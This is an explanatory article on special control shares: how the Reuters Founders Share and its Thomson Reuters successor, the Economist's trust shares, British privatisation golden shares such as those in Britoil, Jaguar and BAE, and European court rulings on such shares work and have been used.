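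The holder of the Founders Share could serve a "Founders Share Control Notice" if it had reasonable grounds to believe that anyone controlled, or was trying to control, 30% of the votes. While the notice was in force, the share carried enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution. The British government's special share in the oil company Britoil could outvote other shareholders in a similar way. Reuters's articles barred anyone from challenging the notice on the ground that it had no reasonable basis, which would have made it hard for a bidder to cause delays by going to court.

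The articles protected these powers from amendment. Each protected clause had a number beginning with the letter F, and the Founders Share carried enough votes to defeat any resolution to change or delete one of these clauses or to remove the letter. The Founders Share Company could also use those votes to defeat a voluntary winding-up, a reconstruction of the company, or a resolution to give any share voting rights different from those of the ordinary shares. For example, Reuters could not have created high-vote shares like those of the Danish foundations without the Founders Share Company's agreement.

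Reuters could issue any number of ordinary shares without weakening the Founders Share, because that share never had a fixed number of votes for the new shares to outweigh.

### How the votes multiply

When the Canadian information company Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, the merged company, Thomson Reuters, created a revised Founders Share. The draft of Thomson Reuters' *Restated Articles of Incorporation* drops the forced sale at 15%. Instead, the share increases the weight of everyone else's votes against an "Acquiring Person". Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, who then chaired the Founders Share Company, confirmed in The Baron's interview *Principles and power* (2014) that the trigger was still 15%. The Baron is a website about Reuters, edited by Barry May, who worked at Reuters for 32 years.

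Once there is an acquirer, the Founders Share Company may vote on any shareholder resolution. For each vote that all the other shareholders cast for or against the resolution, it has one hundred votes on the same side. It must cast all of these votes or none.

Suppose an acquirer holds 40 of a company's 100 votes and supports a resolution that needs a simple majority. The other shareholders cast 15 votes for it and 35 against, and leave 10 unused. Without the Founders Share, the resolution passes by 55 votes to 35. The share adds 1,500 votes for and 3,500 against, so the resolution fails by 3,535 to 1,555 and the acquirer's 40 votes have almost no effect.

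This power gives the decision to the other shareholders, not the Founders Share Company. If most of them side with the acquirer, perhaps because they expect a good price for their shares, multiplying their votes only makes the majority larger. The power therefore protects better against someone who quietly builds up a stake than against a generous bid.

The control notice is the stronger power, but the Founders Share Company can still use it only if someone holds or seeks 30%. The company must now also conclude that the multiplied votes are not enough to uphold the principles. The number of votes it then receives depends on the holdings of "Approved Persons", the shareholders it has formally accepted. The most important of these is the Woodbridge Company, through which the Thomson family owns its shares.

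| Votes held by approved shareholders | Founders Share's votes while a control notice is in force |
|---|---|
| 35% or less | Enough to pass or defeat any resolution |
| More than 35%, but less than the majority the resolution needs | The larger of two numbers: all the acquirers' votes plus one, or enough to complete the majority together with the approved shareholders |
| At least the majority needed, if they vote as they have agreed to | None |

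In the middle band, the Founders Share Company and Woodbridge can win any vote by acting together. For instance, if Woodbridge had 40 of 100 votes and a rival had 35, the Founders Share would carry 36. Woodbridge and the Founders Share Company would together have 76 of the 136 votes, but neither would have a majority alone.

Under the 2008 articles, Thomson Reuters also needs the Founders Share Company's written consent before changing the share's rights "directly or indirectly", issuing most new kinds of voting share, winding itself up, reorganising or merging with an outside company. The merger provision closes the gap that the *Warner* case exposed in Delaware. Any dividend paid in property needs consent too, which would cover a spin-off that gave shareholders shares in the news business.

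### Who chooses the trustees

The Founders Share Company has no shareholders. Its members are also its directors, known as trustees, and they largely choose their own successors. Under the 1997 articles, a committee nominated new trustees, and a majority of the existing trustees had to approve them. The committee included the five longest-serving trustees and the trustees' chairman. The chairman of Reuters appointed two more members, and each of the four newspaper bodies could appoint one unless a trustee it had nominated was already on the committee. The committee's chairman appointed another two after consulting the European Commission on Human Rights. Directors and employees of Reuters could not be trustees.

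Unusual voting rules made it hard for anyone to take control of the trustees. Any two trustees, even in a minority, could require the Founders Share Company to use its share to defeat a change to the share's rights. A single trustee could block a change to the company's articles or purpose, because each trustee who voted against had one more vote than all the possible votes in favour. The same rule let any trustee block a colleague's removal, much as the weighted votes in *Bushell v Faith* protected a company's directors. Reuters had to pay the trustees' expenses, including the cost of going to court to enforce the principles, so they did not need an endowment.

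The present system is similar. Thomson Reuters says there are between 14 and 18 trustees, who must meet at least twice a year. The nomination committee includes the chairman and deputy chairman, two representatives of the Thomson Reuters board, and representatives of certain press associations. The chairman of the trustees has considerable influence, because he or she also appoints five of the committee's members, including three other trustees and two people chosen after consultation with the European Court of Human Rights. The trustees choose their own chairman. In January 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that they had appointed Stephen Toope, a former vice-chancellor of the University of Cambridge, to succeed Kim Williams.

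### No right to appoint Reuters' directors

The Founders Share does not carry a right to appoint directors of Reuters or Thomson Reuters. Its ordinary powers are blocking rights. Under the 1997 articles, its holder could attend and speak at shareholders' meetings but could vote only to protect the share's rights or while a control notice was in force. The 2008 articles reserve no board seats for the holder. They let the board choose its own size, between 5 and 20 members, and the common shareholders elect the directors. Thomson Reuters' *Management Proxy Circular and Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) announced a meeting on 10 June 2026 at which they were due to do so.

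The trustees receive regular reports and may make representations to the board, but they can attend its meetings only by invitation. They can also require the company to call a shareholders' meeting and to send out a statement of up to 5,000 words with the notice.

In an emergency, however, the trustees could decide who sits on the board. If they served a control notice while approved shareholders held 35% or less, the share would carry enough votes to pass any resolution, including one to elect directors. The trustees must withdraw the notice, and so give up that power, once they believe that nobody outside the approved group has 30% or is seeking it.

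### Murdoch's shares

Ellemann-Jensen told The Baron that the 15% limit had been enforced against Rupert Murdoch, the newspaper owner and a Reuters director. Around the time of the flotation, he said, Murdoch built up a stake of more than 15%. Murdoch sold down after the guardians of the Founders Share told him to and warned that they would otherwise sell the shares for him, perhaps at a worse price.

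The story fits the procedure in the articles, but Ellemann-Jensen heard it second-hand from his predecessor as chairman, the Swedish businessman Pehr Gyllenhammar. Reuters Founders Share Company lists Gyllenhammar's first appointment as October 1997, and Ellemann-Jensen became a trustee in 2001, so neither was a trustee when Reuters floated. If the account is right, the threat of a forced sale was enough, so the directors never had to carry one out.

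### Why the trustees accepted Thomson

Thomson agreed to buy Reuters in May 2007 and completed the deal, worth about $17 billion, in April 2008. Woodbridge would own more than half of the combined group. This was hard to reconcile with the principle that Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest, and the old articles gave the trustees the means to refuse. If the 1997 rules were still in force, two dissenting trustees could probably have stopped the takeover, because Reuters would have had to change its 15% limit before a single owner could hold all its shares.

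Ellemann-Jensen gave The Baron several reasons why the trustees accepted the merger with Thomson. The main one was that Reuters no longer had the money to maintain its leading position, as the principle on growth required. He recalled that the Fleet Street boardroom had French Impressionist paintings at his first meeting, that they were gone by his second, and that Reuters had sold the building by his third. The trustees also thought highly of the people they dealt with at Thomson. They secured a promise that the principles would cover the whole merged group and that a new Founders Share would carry the same rights.

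The financial argument is open to question. Reuters made a heavy loss in 2002, but it returned to profit the following year and its revenue was growing again by 2006. Ellemann-Jensen's claim that it would otherwise have continued "down the drain" is one trustee's view, given six years after the event. Even if he was right, the trustees put a general aim to develop the business above an express ban on control by one interest. He admitted that his interviewer, May, had a point in suggesting that the trustees were powerless against a deal that buyer and seller both wanted. He also praised a question from a young journalist in Beijing, who had asked how staff could be sure that trustees who had broken the principle once would not do so again.

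Thomson could not take over Reuters without the agreement of the Founders Share's holder, and the trustees used that position to bargain for new protections. But their agreement was legally a waiver, and in giving it they gave up the principle that the share most obviously existed to defend.

### What Woodbridge promised

A separate contract, the Reuters Trust Principles Support Agreement, sets out Woodbridge's obligations. The draft that Reuters Group filed in February 2008 makes Woodbridge an approved shareholder for as long as the Thomson family controls it. In return, Woodbridge must vote all its shares in line with the principles and use its best efforts as a shareholder to see that the group complies with them.

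The agreement has a procedure for checking those votes. At least ten days before a shareholders' meeting, Woodbridge must tell the Founders Share Company how it intends to vote. If the trustees think the vote would be inconsistent with the principles, Woodbridge's president and the trustees' chairman try to settle the matter. If they fail, it goes to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. Until the arbitrators decide, Woodbridge must not vote on the disputed matter, except to postpone it, and must do what it can to keep the matter off the agenda. The arbitrators can order Woodbridge to comply, so it could not simply break the promise and pay damages.

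Woodbridge also needs the trustees' consent to sell shares to anyone who would become an acquirer, unless the trustees have already approved the buyer. It may not buy so many shares that Thomson Reuters would lose a stock exchange listing. If the trustees ask, Woodbridge must use its right as a shareholder to request a general meeting.

The agreement ends automatically if the Thomson family loses control of Woodbridge. Woodbridge can also end it once its interest in the group falls below 10%. In either case, Woodbridge also loses its status as an approved shareholder, which makes these exits less dangerous. A new owner of Woodbridge would face the Founders Share's full powers unless the trustees approved it.

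Ellemann-Jensen described 35% as the level below which the trustees "have the possibility to step in". The draft articles are more restrictive. Even if Woodbridge's holding fell to 35%, the trustees would gain no votes until they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone else had 30% or was trying to get it, and served a control notice. The notice would revive their old power to decide any resolution.

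The agreement is fairly strict about how Woodbridge votes, but most decisions that affect a newsroom never come to a shareholder vote. The articles require directors to have "due regard" to the principles, as far as their other duties allow. Woodbridge can choose those directors freely, as long as it respects the principles.

### Doubts among former staff

Former Reuters journalists have questioned whether the trustees have much power in practice. The company's website said the trustees had a duty to ensure compliance "to the extent possible". When May asked about that phrase, Ellemann-Jensen cheerfully called it a "cover my arse clause" and defended it, saying the trustees could not investigate every part of a company with 60,000 employees.

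The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014) reports that he also told the Reuter Society in October 2014 that the trustees lacked the powers to get "strong and tough" with management. They did not act as a complaints committee, and he thought they achieved more by promoting attitudes, such as the view that news was an asset, not a cost. He believed they had succeeded in keeping senior editors close to the chief executive in the company's hierarchy.

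The trustees had also spent years discussing Breakingviews, Reuters' commentary service, without reaching a conclusion. Ellemann-Jensen accepted that opinion columns were hard to reconcile with freedom from bias. Reuters does not need the trustees' consent to publish a column. May noted that only four of the 16 trustees seemed to have real media credentials.

Thomson Reuters at first had two parent companies, one in Toronto and one in London, with a Founders Share in each. When the group planned to drop the London company, a former editor feared that this arrangement was at risk. The editor-in-chief at the time replied, in The Baron's *Thomson Reuters' share structure*, that the London share would disappear with its company but the Toronto share would remain, and this happened in 2009. The Founders Share has survived three reorganisations, in 1998, 2008 and 2009, each time because the company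 agreed to recreate or keep it.

### The sale of the data business

For decades, the business of selling financial data and trading terminals to banks supported Reuters' news service. In October 2018, Thomson Reuters sold 55% of that business to investors led by the private equity firm Blackstone, in a deal that valued the whole business at about $20 billion. The buyers named it Refinitiv, and the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) bought it in 2021.

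To replace the internal support, Refinitiv signed a 30-year contract to buy news from Reuters for at least $325 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The contract provided about half of Reuters News's revenue in 2019. Guaranteed income until 2048 is unusual for a news organisation, and it arguably helps the newsroom more from year to year than the Founders Share does. But the income comes from an ordinary commercial contract that makes Reuters dependent on one large customer, and the Founders Share carries no power to extend it.

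The trustees have a say over a sale of the news business itself. Thomson Reuters now states that it must seek the Founders Share Company's prior consent before any sale of the Reuters news business or other material transaction involving it. It attributes the trustees' rights to the Founders Share and "other contractual arrangements" together. The 2008 articles do not list such a sale among the acts that need consent, and in 2014 Ellemann-Jensen could only guess that the trustees would use the share to prevent one. The consent requirement is useful because a parent company can sell a subsidiary without any change in its own shareholders.

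The principle on ownership has also changed. In the 2008 articles, it barred any one interest from taking over the entire Thomson Reuters group, but the current version refers only to Reuters. Both versions are hard to reconcile with the facts, since one family controls the group, which owns Reuters. In practice, the principle now means that control may pass only to someone the trustees have approved.

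Woodbridge's stake in Thomson Reuters has grown from 55% in 2014 to about 70% now, so it normally has the majority it needs without other shareholders' votes. As long as Woodbridge votes as it has promised, a control notice would give the Founders Share no votes. David Thomson chairs the board.

News is a small part of Thomson Reuters. The company's *First Quarter Report* (2026) gives total revenue of $2,087 million for January to March 2026. The legal, corporate and tax divisions brought in $1,774 million and the print division $112 million, which leaves roughly $200 million, or a tenth, for Reuters. Reuters' earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell by 13% from a year earlier, while those of the three main divisions rose by 9%. Reuters reaches financial firms only through LSEG's products. One quarter is weak evidence, but a division this small depends heavily on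 the goodwill of its parent's board, which the trustees do not choose.

### The Economist: seats for some, vetoes for others

The Economist's parent company has ordinary shares, A special shares, B special shares and 100 trust shares. Its board has up to 13 seats. Holders of the A special shares, who include several long-standing family shareholders and current and former staff, can appoint seven directors. The holder of the B special shares can appoint six, so anyone who buys those shares gets a large minority of the seats.

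Trustees hold the trust shares, which carry no dividends and no ordinary vote. The trustees must consent to any transfer of A or B special shares, and to the appointment of The Economist's editor and the company's chairman. Investors, not the trustees, hold the rights to appoint directors, but the trustees decide which investors may acquire those rights.

The Economist's trustees can veto the appointment of an editor, a power that the Founders Share's terms do not give the trustees at Reuters. This gives them a say in one of the most important editorial decisions every time the post changes hands, not only when someone tries to take over the company. They can block the board's candidate but cannot make it propose the one they would prefer.

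The sale of Pearson's half of the business in 2015 was a serious test of the arrangement. Pearson, an education and publishing company, had owned all the B special shares through the *Financial Times*. Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family, bought them for £59.5 million and 6.3 million ordinary shares for £227.5 million. The Economist's parent bought back Pearson's remaining ordinary shares for £182 million. Exor's stake rose from 4.7% to 43.4%, making it by far the largest shareholder.

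The company tightened its rules as part of the deal. No shareholder may now cast more than 20% of the votes or own more than half of the shares. Exor, which has 43.4% of the capital, can therefore cast at most 20% of the votes. It has six of the 13 board seats. Woodbridge accepted limits on how it could use its votes at Thomson Reuters, but it kept the votes and the power to elect the whole board.

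Exor paid about £36.11 for each ordinary share and £47.22 for each of the 1.26 million B special shares, or 31% more, which gives a rough idea of what the six seats were worth. The premium is not a precise valuation, because the two sides negotiated one package and may have divided the total somewhat arbitrarily. It does show that investors who hold an appointment right can sell it at a profit, so someone has to vet the buyer. By contrast, the Founders Share Company's memorandum forbids it to dispose of the Founders Share.

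In 2025, Lynn Forester de Rothschild's family began looking for a buyer for another large holding, its stake of just over a quarter of the company. The 20% limit on votes applies to whoever owns those shares, and the trustees must approve the transfer of any A special shares among them.

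## Golden shares in Britain's privatised companies, 1982 to the present

When British governments sold state companies in the 1980s and 1990s, they often kept a single £1 share, which officials called a special share. Like the Reuters Founders Share, it mostly carried blocking rights, but its holder was a minister, who might have political reasons not to use them. The oil company Britoil, which floated in 1982, had one of the first. The government still holds special shares in the defence manufacturers BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce.

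### Why ministers kept a share

A Treasury minister told Parliament that the government kept special shares only where it judged that it needed "specific limited powers" over a company's future ownership, control or conduct (Hansard, 1996). Nicholas Ridley, the trade and industry secretary, had explained in December 1989 that shares with no time limit protected national security, while time-limited shares shielded companies for a few years as they recovered from state ownership (Hansard, 1989). He held the first kind in British Telecom, Cable and Wireless, British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce, and the second in British Steel and Jaguar. But ministers interpreted security loosely, and also held shares without a time limit in a ferry company and several electricity companies (Hansard, 1998).

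The terms varied, but most special shares combined some of the following:

- **A cap on holdings.** Nobody could hold more than a set proportion of the company, often 15%. Some caps applied to every shareholder and others only to foreigners.
- **Consent to large changes.** The company needed the minister's agreement to wind itself up or, in some cases, to sell a large part of its business.
- **Nationality rules.** A set proportion of the directors had to be British, and often the chief executive too.
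- **Government directors.** In a few companies the minister could appoint one or two members of the board.
- **Redemption.** The minister could usually hand the share back at any time for its face value.

Most of these rules were ordinary clauses in the articles, which shareholders could normally have deleted with 75% of the votes. The special share prevented this by making any such deletion a change to the minister's class right, which required written consent. A bidder could not buy the share either. When an opposition MP asked in 1990 whether the government had considered selling its Britoil share to BP, the energy secretary replied that only a minister or the Treasury Solicitor could hold it (Hansard, 1990).

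### Government directors at British Telecom

British Telecom's special share dated from its flotation in 1984 and let the government appoint up to two directors. Hansard (1993) lists the four people it chose. Graeme Odgers and John Raisman joined in September 1984, and Paul Bosonnet took over when Odgers left in 1986. Raisman left in 1987, and the government waited a year before nominating Geoffrey Mulcahy. The government did not replace Bosonnet when he left in 1991, and in March 1993 it said it had no plans to appoint a second director. By then Mulcahy was also a BT director in his own right, so the government's power of appointment was not adding anybody to the board.

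Two directors could raise ministers' concerns but could not outvote the rest of the board. The board also set these directors' pay, within a limit that shareholders had agreed, according to Hansard (1990). The two directors' influence is hard to judge, because boards meet in private.

In July 1997 the new Labour government told BT that it was willing to give up the share. The government said the decision had no implications for other special shares (Hansard 1997). BT paid £1 for the share on 10 September, according to a later answer in Hansard (1997), and the government lost its veto and its right to appoint directors. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that the share was meant to prevent a hostile foreign takeover and that BT believed the government no longer needed this protection.

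### Nationality rules at BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce

British Aerospace, which became BAE Systems in 1999, also had a government director. Its articles limited total foreign ownership to 49.5% of the shares, and by 25 March 2002 foreigners held 48.79%. The next day BAE Systems (2002) announced that the trade and industry secretary had agreed to remove this limit and give up the right to a government director. She also relaxed the rule that every executive director must be British. If foreign holdings had passed 49.5% before shareholders approved the changes in May, BAE would have had to serve notices on the excess shares, and the owners could not have voted those shares at the meeting.

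Rolls-Royce similarly removed its 49.5% limit and reduced the required proportion of British directors from 75% to a simple majority. Both companies kept a 15% limit on any single foreign holding.

BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) call British control of the company a "cardinal principle". Article 33 enforces the 15% limit much as Reuters' old articles did, by suspending votes and forcing a sale, but it applies only to foreigners. A British company also counts as foreign if foreigners make up at least a third of its directors or hold more than 30% of its votes. BAE itself would probably have counted as foreign under that test in 2002.

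BAE's chief executive and any executive chair must be British. If the chair and deputy chair are both non-executive, at least one of them must be British. Article 65 also requires a British majority on the board. If half or more of the directors are foreign, the most recently appointed foreign directors lose their seats until the British are a majority again. Under article 83, the board cannot normally do business unless more than half of the directors present and entitled to vote are British.

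The minister has no vote at BAE's shareholders' meetings, but must consent in writing before the company changes any of these rules. The special share does not cover sales of factories or divisions, and it would not stop a wholly British buyer from taking over the company.

Rolls-Royce's special share restricts what the company can sell. Under article 18 of its *Articles of Association*, Rolls-Royce needs the minister's written consent to wind itself up voluntarily. It also needs consent to dispose of all or a material part of the group, or of its nuclear business, which makes propulsion units for submarines. A part is material if it represents at least 25% of net assets or of average profits over three years, or if its price is at least 25% of net assets. Rolls-Royce is also treated as making a disposal if a subsidiary issues so many shares to outsiders that Rolls-Royce loses control of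 it. The article adds connected sales together, but a series of unconnected sales, each below 25%, would not need consent.

If Rolls-Royce proposes to change a definition in its articles, the minister has 20 business days to object that the change would harm the special share. If the minister does not object in that time, the company may proceed. Rolls-Royce's *Board Governance* (2024) says that at least half of the board must be British, a slightly weaker requirement than the majority agreed in 2002.

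### BP's bid for Britoil

As energy secretary in 1982, Nigel Lawson told Parliament that the special share in Britoil would be "the most formidable deterrent" to any bidder the government considered unacceptable. By December 1987 he was Chancellor, and BP, Britain's largest company, was buying Britoil's shares. On 18 December the Treasury said it intended to use the special share to stop any bidder from gaining control of Britoil's board.

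Lawson explained in Hansard (1988) that article 71C of Britoil's articles of association would take effect once anyone made a formal offer for more than half of the shares or gained control of that many. The government could then call a shareholders' meeting and outvote all the other shareholders on any resolution. Another article gave the directors sole charge of the business, so whoever controlled the board would control the company.

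BP went ahead anyway. On 1 February 1988, according to Hansard (1988), Lawson told MPs that the American oil company Arco had agreed to sell its 24% of Britoil to BP. BP already held 29.8%, so this gave it nearly 54%. The opposition spokesman John Smith demanded that Lawson keep Britoil wholly independent. Lawson replied that he had promised only to prevent unacceptable changes of control, and that whether BP was acceptable would depend on talks with the company.

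The two sides reached an agreement by 23 February, when BP owned about 80% of Britoil. Hansard (1988) records BP's main assurances:

- It would seek to increase the recoverable reserves of Britoil's North Sea oilfields by at least 5%.
- By 1990 it planned to spend £300 million to £325 million a year on North Sea exploration, compared with about £200 million in 1988 for the two companies together.
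- The total number of employees in Aberdeen and Glasgow would not fall as a result of the takeover, and at least 50 to 75 senior and technical staff would move to Scotland.
- Glasgow would become the headquarters for the two companies' British exploration and production, and for BP's Norwegian and Irish interests.
- BP and the government would agree on a chairman with no previous BP connections and on most of the other non-executive directors. BP alone would nominate the chief executive and the other executives.

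In return, the government said it did not intend to use the special share while BP complied. Lawson said the government could still remove the entire board if BP broke its word. Smith called the settlement a "pathetic exercise in window dressing". Another MP, Alex Salmond, objected that the exploration budget for 1990 was smaller than the two companies' combined spending in 1985. Lawson answered that the oil price had collapsed in between.

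Lawson had a practical reason to settle. To keep BP out of the boardroom, the government would have had to choose, perhaps for many years, the directors of a company that BP mostly owned, which would have been an odd outcome for a privatisation.

In July 1990 the energy minister Peter Morrison announced that BP had kept its promises and that the government would redeem the share. He said that estimated reserves in Britoil's producing fields had risen by 24.5%, that BP expected to spend £310 million on exploration that year, and that it had about 500 more jobs in Scotland than in 1988 (Hansard, 1990). His opponent Frank Dobson replied that the House of Commons Energy Committee had recommended keeping the share for the time being and doubted whether BP had acted in the spirit of its assurances on jobs. McGregor, in The Herald, contrasted the committee's tone with the government's "considerably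 softer line".

Part of the dispute was about what to count. BP's total of 87 wells for 1990 included ten attributed to another oil company, Oryx, and Dobson complained that BP was counting areas it no longer owned. On the government's count, BP met the numerical targets, but nobody can know how much of the work it would have done without promising it. BP's letter of assurances covered the period up to 1990, and the government had no special power over what BP did after the share was redeemed. Britoil had lasted just over five years as an independent company.

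### Ford's bid for Jaguar

When the government sold Jaguar in 1984, the carmaker's articles barred anyone from holding more than 15% of it until the end of 1990. A special share protected that limit, and the company was to redeem the share on 31 December 1990, according to Hansard (1988).

Ridley gave up the protection fourteen months early. On 31 October 1989, he said he would consent to removing the limit if shareholders approved the change by a 75% majority (Hansard, 1989). *Britain Eases Curb On Jaguar* (Prokesch, 1989) reported that the decision surprised Jaguar. According to Hansard's *Jaguar plc*, the company's chairman, Sir John Egan, learned of it at 11.45 that morning, less than four hours before Ridley spoke.

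Ridley argued that Jaguar needed a stronger partner and was already talking to several companies, which could not plan properly without knowing what he would do. The opposition spokesman Bryan Gould attacked the decision, but in September he had written to ask whether settling the matter might be better than waiting for the share to expire. Gould also asked why Ridley had not demanded assurances from the bidders, as Lawson had from BP. Ridley said that protecting the company was the board's job, and that because the share would soon expire, a bidder could have waited and left him with no bargaining position.

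He added that the share had never given ministers control over the location of factories or research. This was a weaker reason, because Lawson had used a right to control Britoil's board to obtain promises about exploration and jobs. The expiry date was a more important difference, since BP could not have waited for Britoil's share to expire.

After Ridley's announcement, the 15% limit was still in Jaguar's articles. Shareholders with just over a quarter of the votes cast could have kept it, but they had a financial reason to accept a high bid. According to *1990*, a history of the carmaker, Egan had thought he was close to a deal with General Motors when Ford stepped in. Ford paid £1.6 billion. *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989) reported that General Motors declined to bid and said Ford's price "could not be justified". Shareholders approved the takeover on 1 December, and five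 days later Ridley confirmed that he had obtained no assurances from Ford.

### How many shares there were

In November 1998 the Treasury said that the government had issued 51 golden shares in privatisations and still held 20, of which 17 had no time limit (Hansard). A longer list in Hansard (2000) names 32 companies whose special shares had ended since 1980 and 26 that still had one. It includes some bodies missing from the 1998 table, such as Eurostar's British company, and the minister who supplied it warned that it might be incomplete. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against the government's special share in the airports company BAA. By March 2014 the government held special shares in 11 companies, according to a National Audit Office figure in a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament.

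Most of the golden shares that had ended by 2000 were in regional utilities, 12 in electricity and 10 in water. These shares were temporary, and the 12 in electricity had the same expiry date, 31 March 1995 (Hansard, 1995).

The official lists do not show how often ministers used their powers, and any count would depend on what qualifies as use. At Britoil the government obtained concessions because it could have outvoted BP, though it never did. At BAE and Rolls-Royce it used its power of consent to loosen the rules. But in 1996, when the American utility Southern Company was considering a bid for the electricity generator National Power, ministers made clear that they would keep the special share, and no bid followed.

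### Deterrence or irrelevance

Lawson claimed that Britoil's special share had prevented a foreign takeover. If special shares work by discouraging bids, one may succeed completely without a minister ever using it. But the absence of bids is poor evidence of deterrence, because a company that nobody wants to buy will attract none either.

Expiry dates fixed in advance allow a better test of whether golden shares deterred bidders. If they did, takeovers should be rare before the date and common soon after it. The regional electricity companies fit this pattern closely. Nobody bought any of the twelve between their flotation in December 1990 and the expiry of the golden shares in March 1995, although Trafalgar House bid for one shortly before the expiry. Within about two years after that, buyers had acquired or agreed to acquire eleven.

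The special shares in the ten water companies had also ended by early 1995, but buyers took over only two of those companies by the end of 1996. Mergers between large water companies faced a compulsory competition inquiry, so some obstacles remained. The comparison suggests that the special shares in the electricity companies had held back buyers who were eager and otherwise free to bid. It is not conclusive, because American utilities had only recently gained more freedom to invest abroad, and the electricity companies had by then shown how profitable they were.

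Share prices could provide further evidence. If investors believe that a special share is keeping bidders away, the company's share price should jump when a minister unexpectedly gives up the special share. Jaguar is an imperfect test because Ford and General Motors were already interested in the company. Internal papers showing that a bidder had dropped a planned bid because of the special share would be stronger evidence.

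Ordinary law can sometimes serve the same purpose as a golden share. The government took no special share in BP when it sold its remaining stake in 1987. A minister explained in Hansard (1988) that this was because BP was a long-standing company that had always been in the private sector. After the Kuwait Investment Office built up a large holding in BP, the government accepted the competition authority's recommendation that the Office reduce it to 9.9%. Since January 2022 ministers have also had a general power to block acquisitions on national security grounds, which makes special shares in defence companies less necessary.

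A special share deters a bidder only if the bidder expects the minister to use it. BP judged correctly that the government would rather negotiate than use its share, and after Jaguar any buyer that ministers found acceptable had less to fear. The shares were more reliable against bidders that ministers already wanted to keep out.

The government still uses golden shares to bargain. In 2025, EP Group, controlled by the Czech businessman Daniel Křetínský, bought Royal Mail's parent company. As part of the deal, ministers obtained legally binding undertakings on Royal Mail's headquarters, tax residence, workforce and universal service duty, according to UK Government Investments' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). The deal also gave the government a new golden share, so Royal Mail needs government consent to move its headquarters or tax residence abroad.

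## Government golden shares since 2000: struck down in Europe, revived in the United States and China

From 2002 the European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, found that golden shares or similar state powers in at least seven countries, including Britain, broke the Union's rule on the free movement of capital. Britain left the Union in 2020, so it could take its new golden share in Royal Mail's parent company without considering EU law. The United States government has also recently taken a golden share in a steelmaker, and Chinese state bodies have bought tiny stakes with board seats in subsidiaries of large internet companies.

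### The European test

The treaty prohibits all restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and buying shares counts as a movement of capital. A rule can be a restriction even if it treats everyone alike. France argued that its golden share in an oil company applied equally to French and foreign investors, but the European Court of Justice held that a rule is a restriction if it discourages investors in other member states from buying shares. Most golden shares probably have this effect, because they let a government overrule whoever buys the company.

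The European Court of Justice explained in *Commission v Belgium* (2002) that a government can still justify a restriction, but only if it serves public security or another overriding public interest. A government can rely on public security only when there is a real and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and it cannot decide alone what qualifies. The restriction must also be proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim and goes no further than necessary.

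The European Court of Justice adds two requirements when a government has the power to approve transactions in advance. The government must use objective criteria that companies know beforehand, and anyone affected must be able to challenge its decision in court. According to the Court's summary of its first three golden share rulings, a government's own financial interests can never justify a restriction.

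### Why Belgium's powers survived

The Court gave those three rulings on 4 June 2002. Portugal had the weakest case. Its laws limited how much foreigners could own of certain privatised companies, including banks, insurers, and energy and transport businesses. Anyone who wanted more than 10% of one of these companies needed the finance minister's permission. The limit on foreigners was openly discriminatory, and Portugal defended the permission rule partly by citing its financial interests.

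France had a better reason for its golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. It argued that in an oil crisis it would have to requisition Elf's crude reserves abroad, which would be possible only if the company's decision-making centre stayed in France. Investors needed a minister's approval before their holdings passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company, and the minister could oppose the sale of majority stakes in four subsidiaries. The Court accepted that protecting oil supplies was a legitimate aim. But the decree creating the share mentioned only protecting the national interest, so investors could not tell when the minister would refuse. The Court held that such wide discretion went further than the aim required.

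Belgium had golden shares in the pipeline owner SNTC and the gas distributor Distrigaz. The minister had 21 days after being notified to oppose the sale, pledging or change of use of SNTC's main pipelines or Distrigaz's strategic assets. The minister could also appoint two non-voting government representatives to each board. If they thought a board decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. The request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within eight working days.

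The Court upheld these powers for several reasons. The companies did not need permission in advance, and the minister had to act within strict time limits. The powers covered only strategic assets and management decisions about them, and the minister could intervene only if the aims of energy policy were under threat. The minister also had to give formal reasons, which a court could review. The European Commission, which had brought the case, had suggested long-term supply contracts and licensing as alternatives, but the Court doubted that these would allow a quick enough response in a crisis.

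Belgium's powers protected physical networks and did not restrict who could buy the companies' shares, which probably mattered more than the timing of the government's intervention or the wording of the decrees. Timing alone cannot explain the different results, since France's power over Elf's subsidiaries also applied only after the company had made a decision, and it still failed. Belgium's decrees were not much more precise either, since they referred to "the national interest in the energy sector". Belgium also benefited because the Commission had not contradicted its statement that ministers had to give reasons and that courts could review them, and the Court relied on that statement. Belgium had said in 1998 that it had never used the powers, so the Court had no record of how ministers behaved in practice.

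### BAA and the British defence

Britain had supported Belgium in that case, but it defended its own golden share in BAA, which owned Heathrow and other airports, on different grounds. BAA's articles prevented anyone from acquiring more than 15% of its voting shares, and the company needed the government's consent to wind itself up or dispose of an airport. According to the European Court of Justice's *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003), Britain argued that the articles were not a restriction, because they were a matter of private company law and did not affect market access. It expressly declined to argue that the public interest justified them.

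The Court rejected Britain's argument in May 2003, so it never considered whether airports were important enough to justify the share. The right to veto the sale of an airport resembled Belgium's power over pipelines and might have survived if it had come with clear criteria and deadlines. The 15% cap would have been harder to defend because it excluded all large investors, including those that posed no danger.

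On the same day, the Court ruled against Spain, which required prior approval for major decisions at five privatised companies. The Court accepted that supplies of oil, electricity and telecommunications could raise questions of public security, but it found no such justification for controls on a tobacco company and a commercial bank. The rules for the other three companies failed because they gave officials too much discretion. Spain's rules were due to expire after ten years, but the Court held that this did not make them lawful. A sunset clause like those in the British electricity companies' special shares would therefore not have been a sufficient defence.

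The British government gave up its BAA share later in 2003. Breaking Travel News' *UK Government Gives Up BAA Stake* suggested that the company could now become a takeover target. The European Commission (2004) closed its case against Britain the following year. In 2006, a consortium led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA. Because the takeover came about three years after the government gave up the share, it is weaker evidence that golden shares deter takeovers than the rush to buy electricity companies in 1995.

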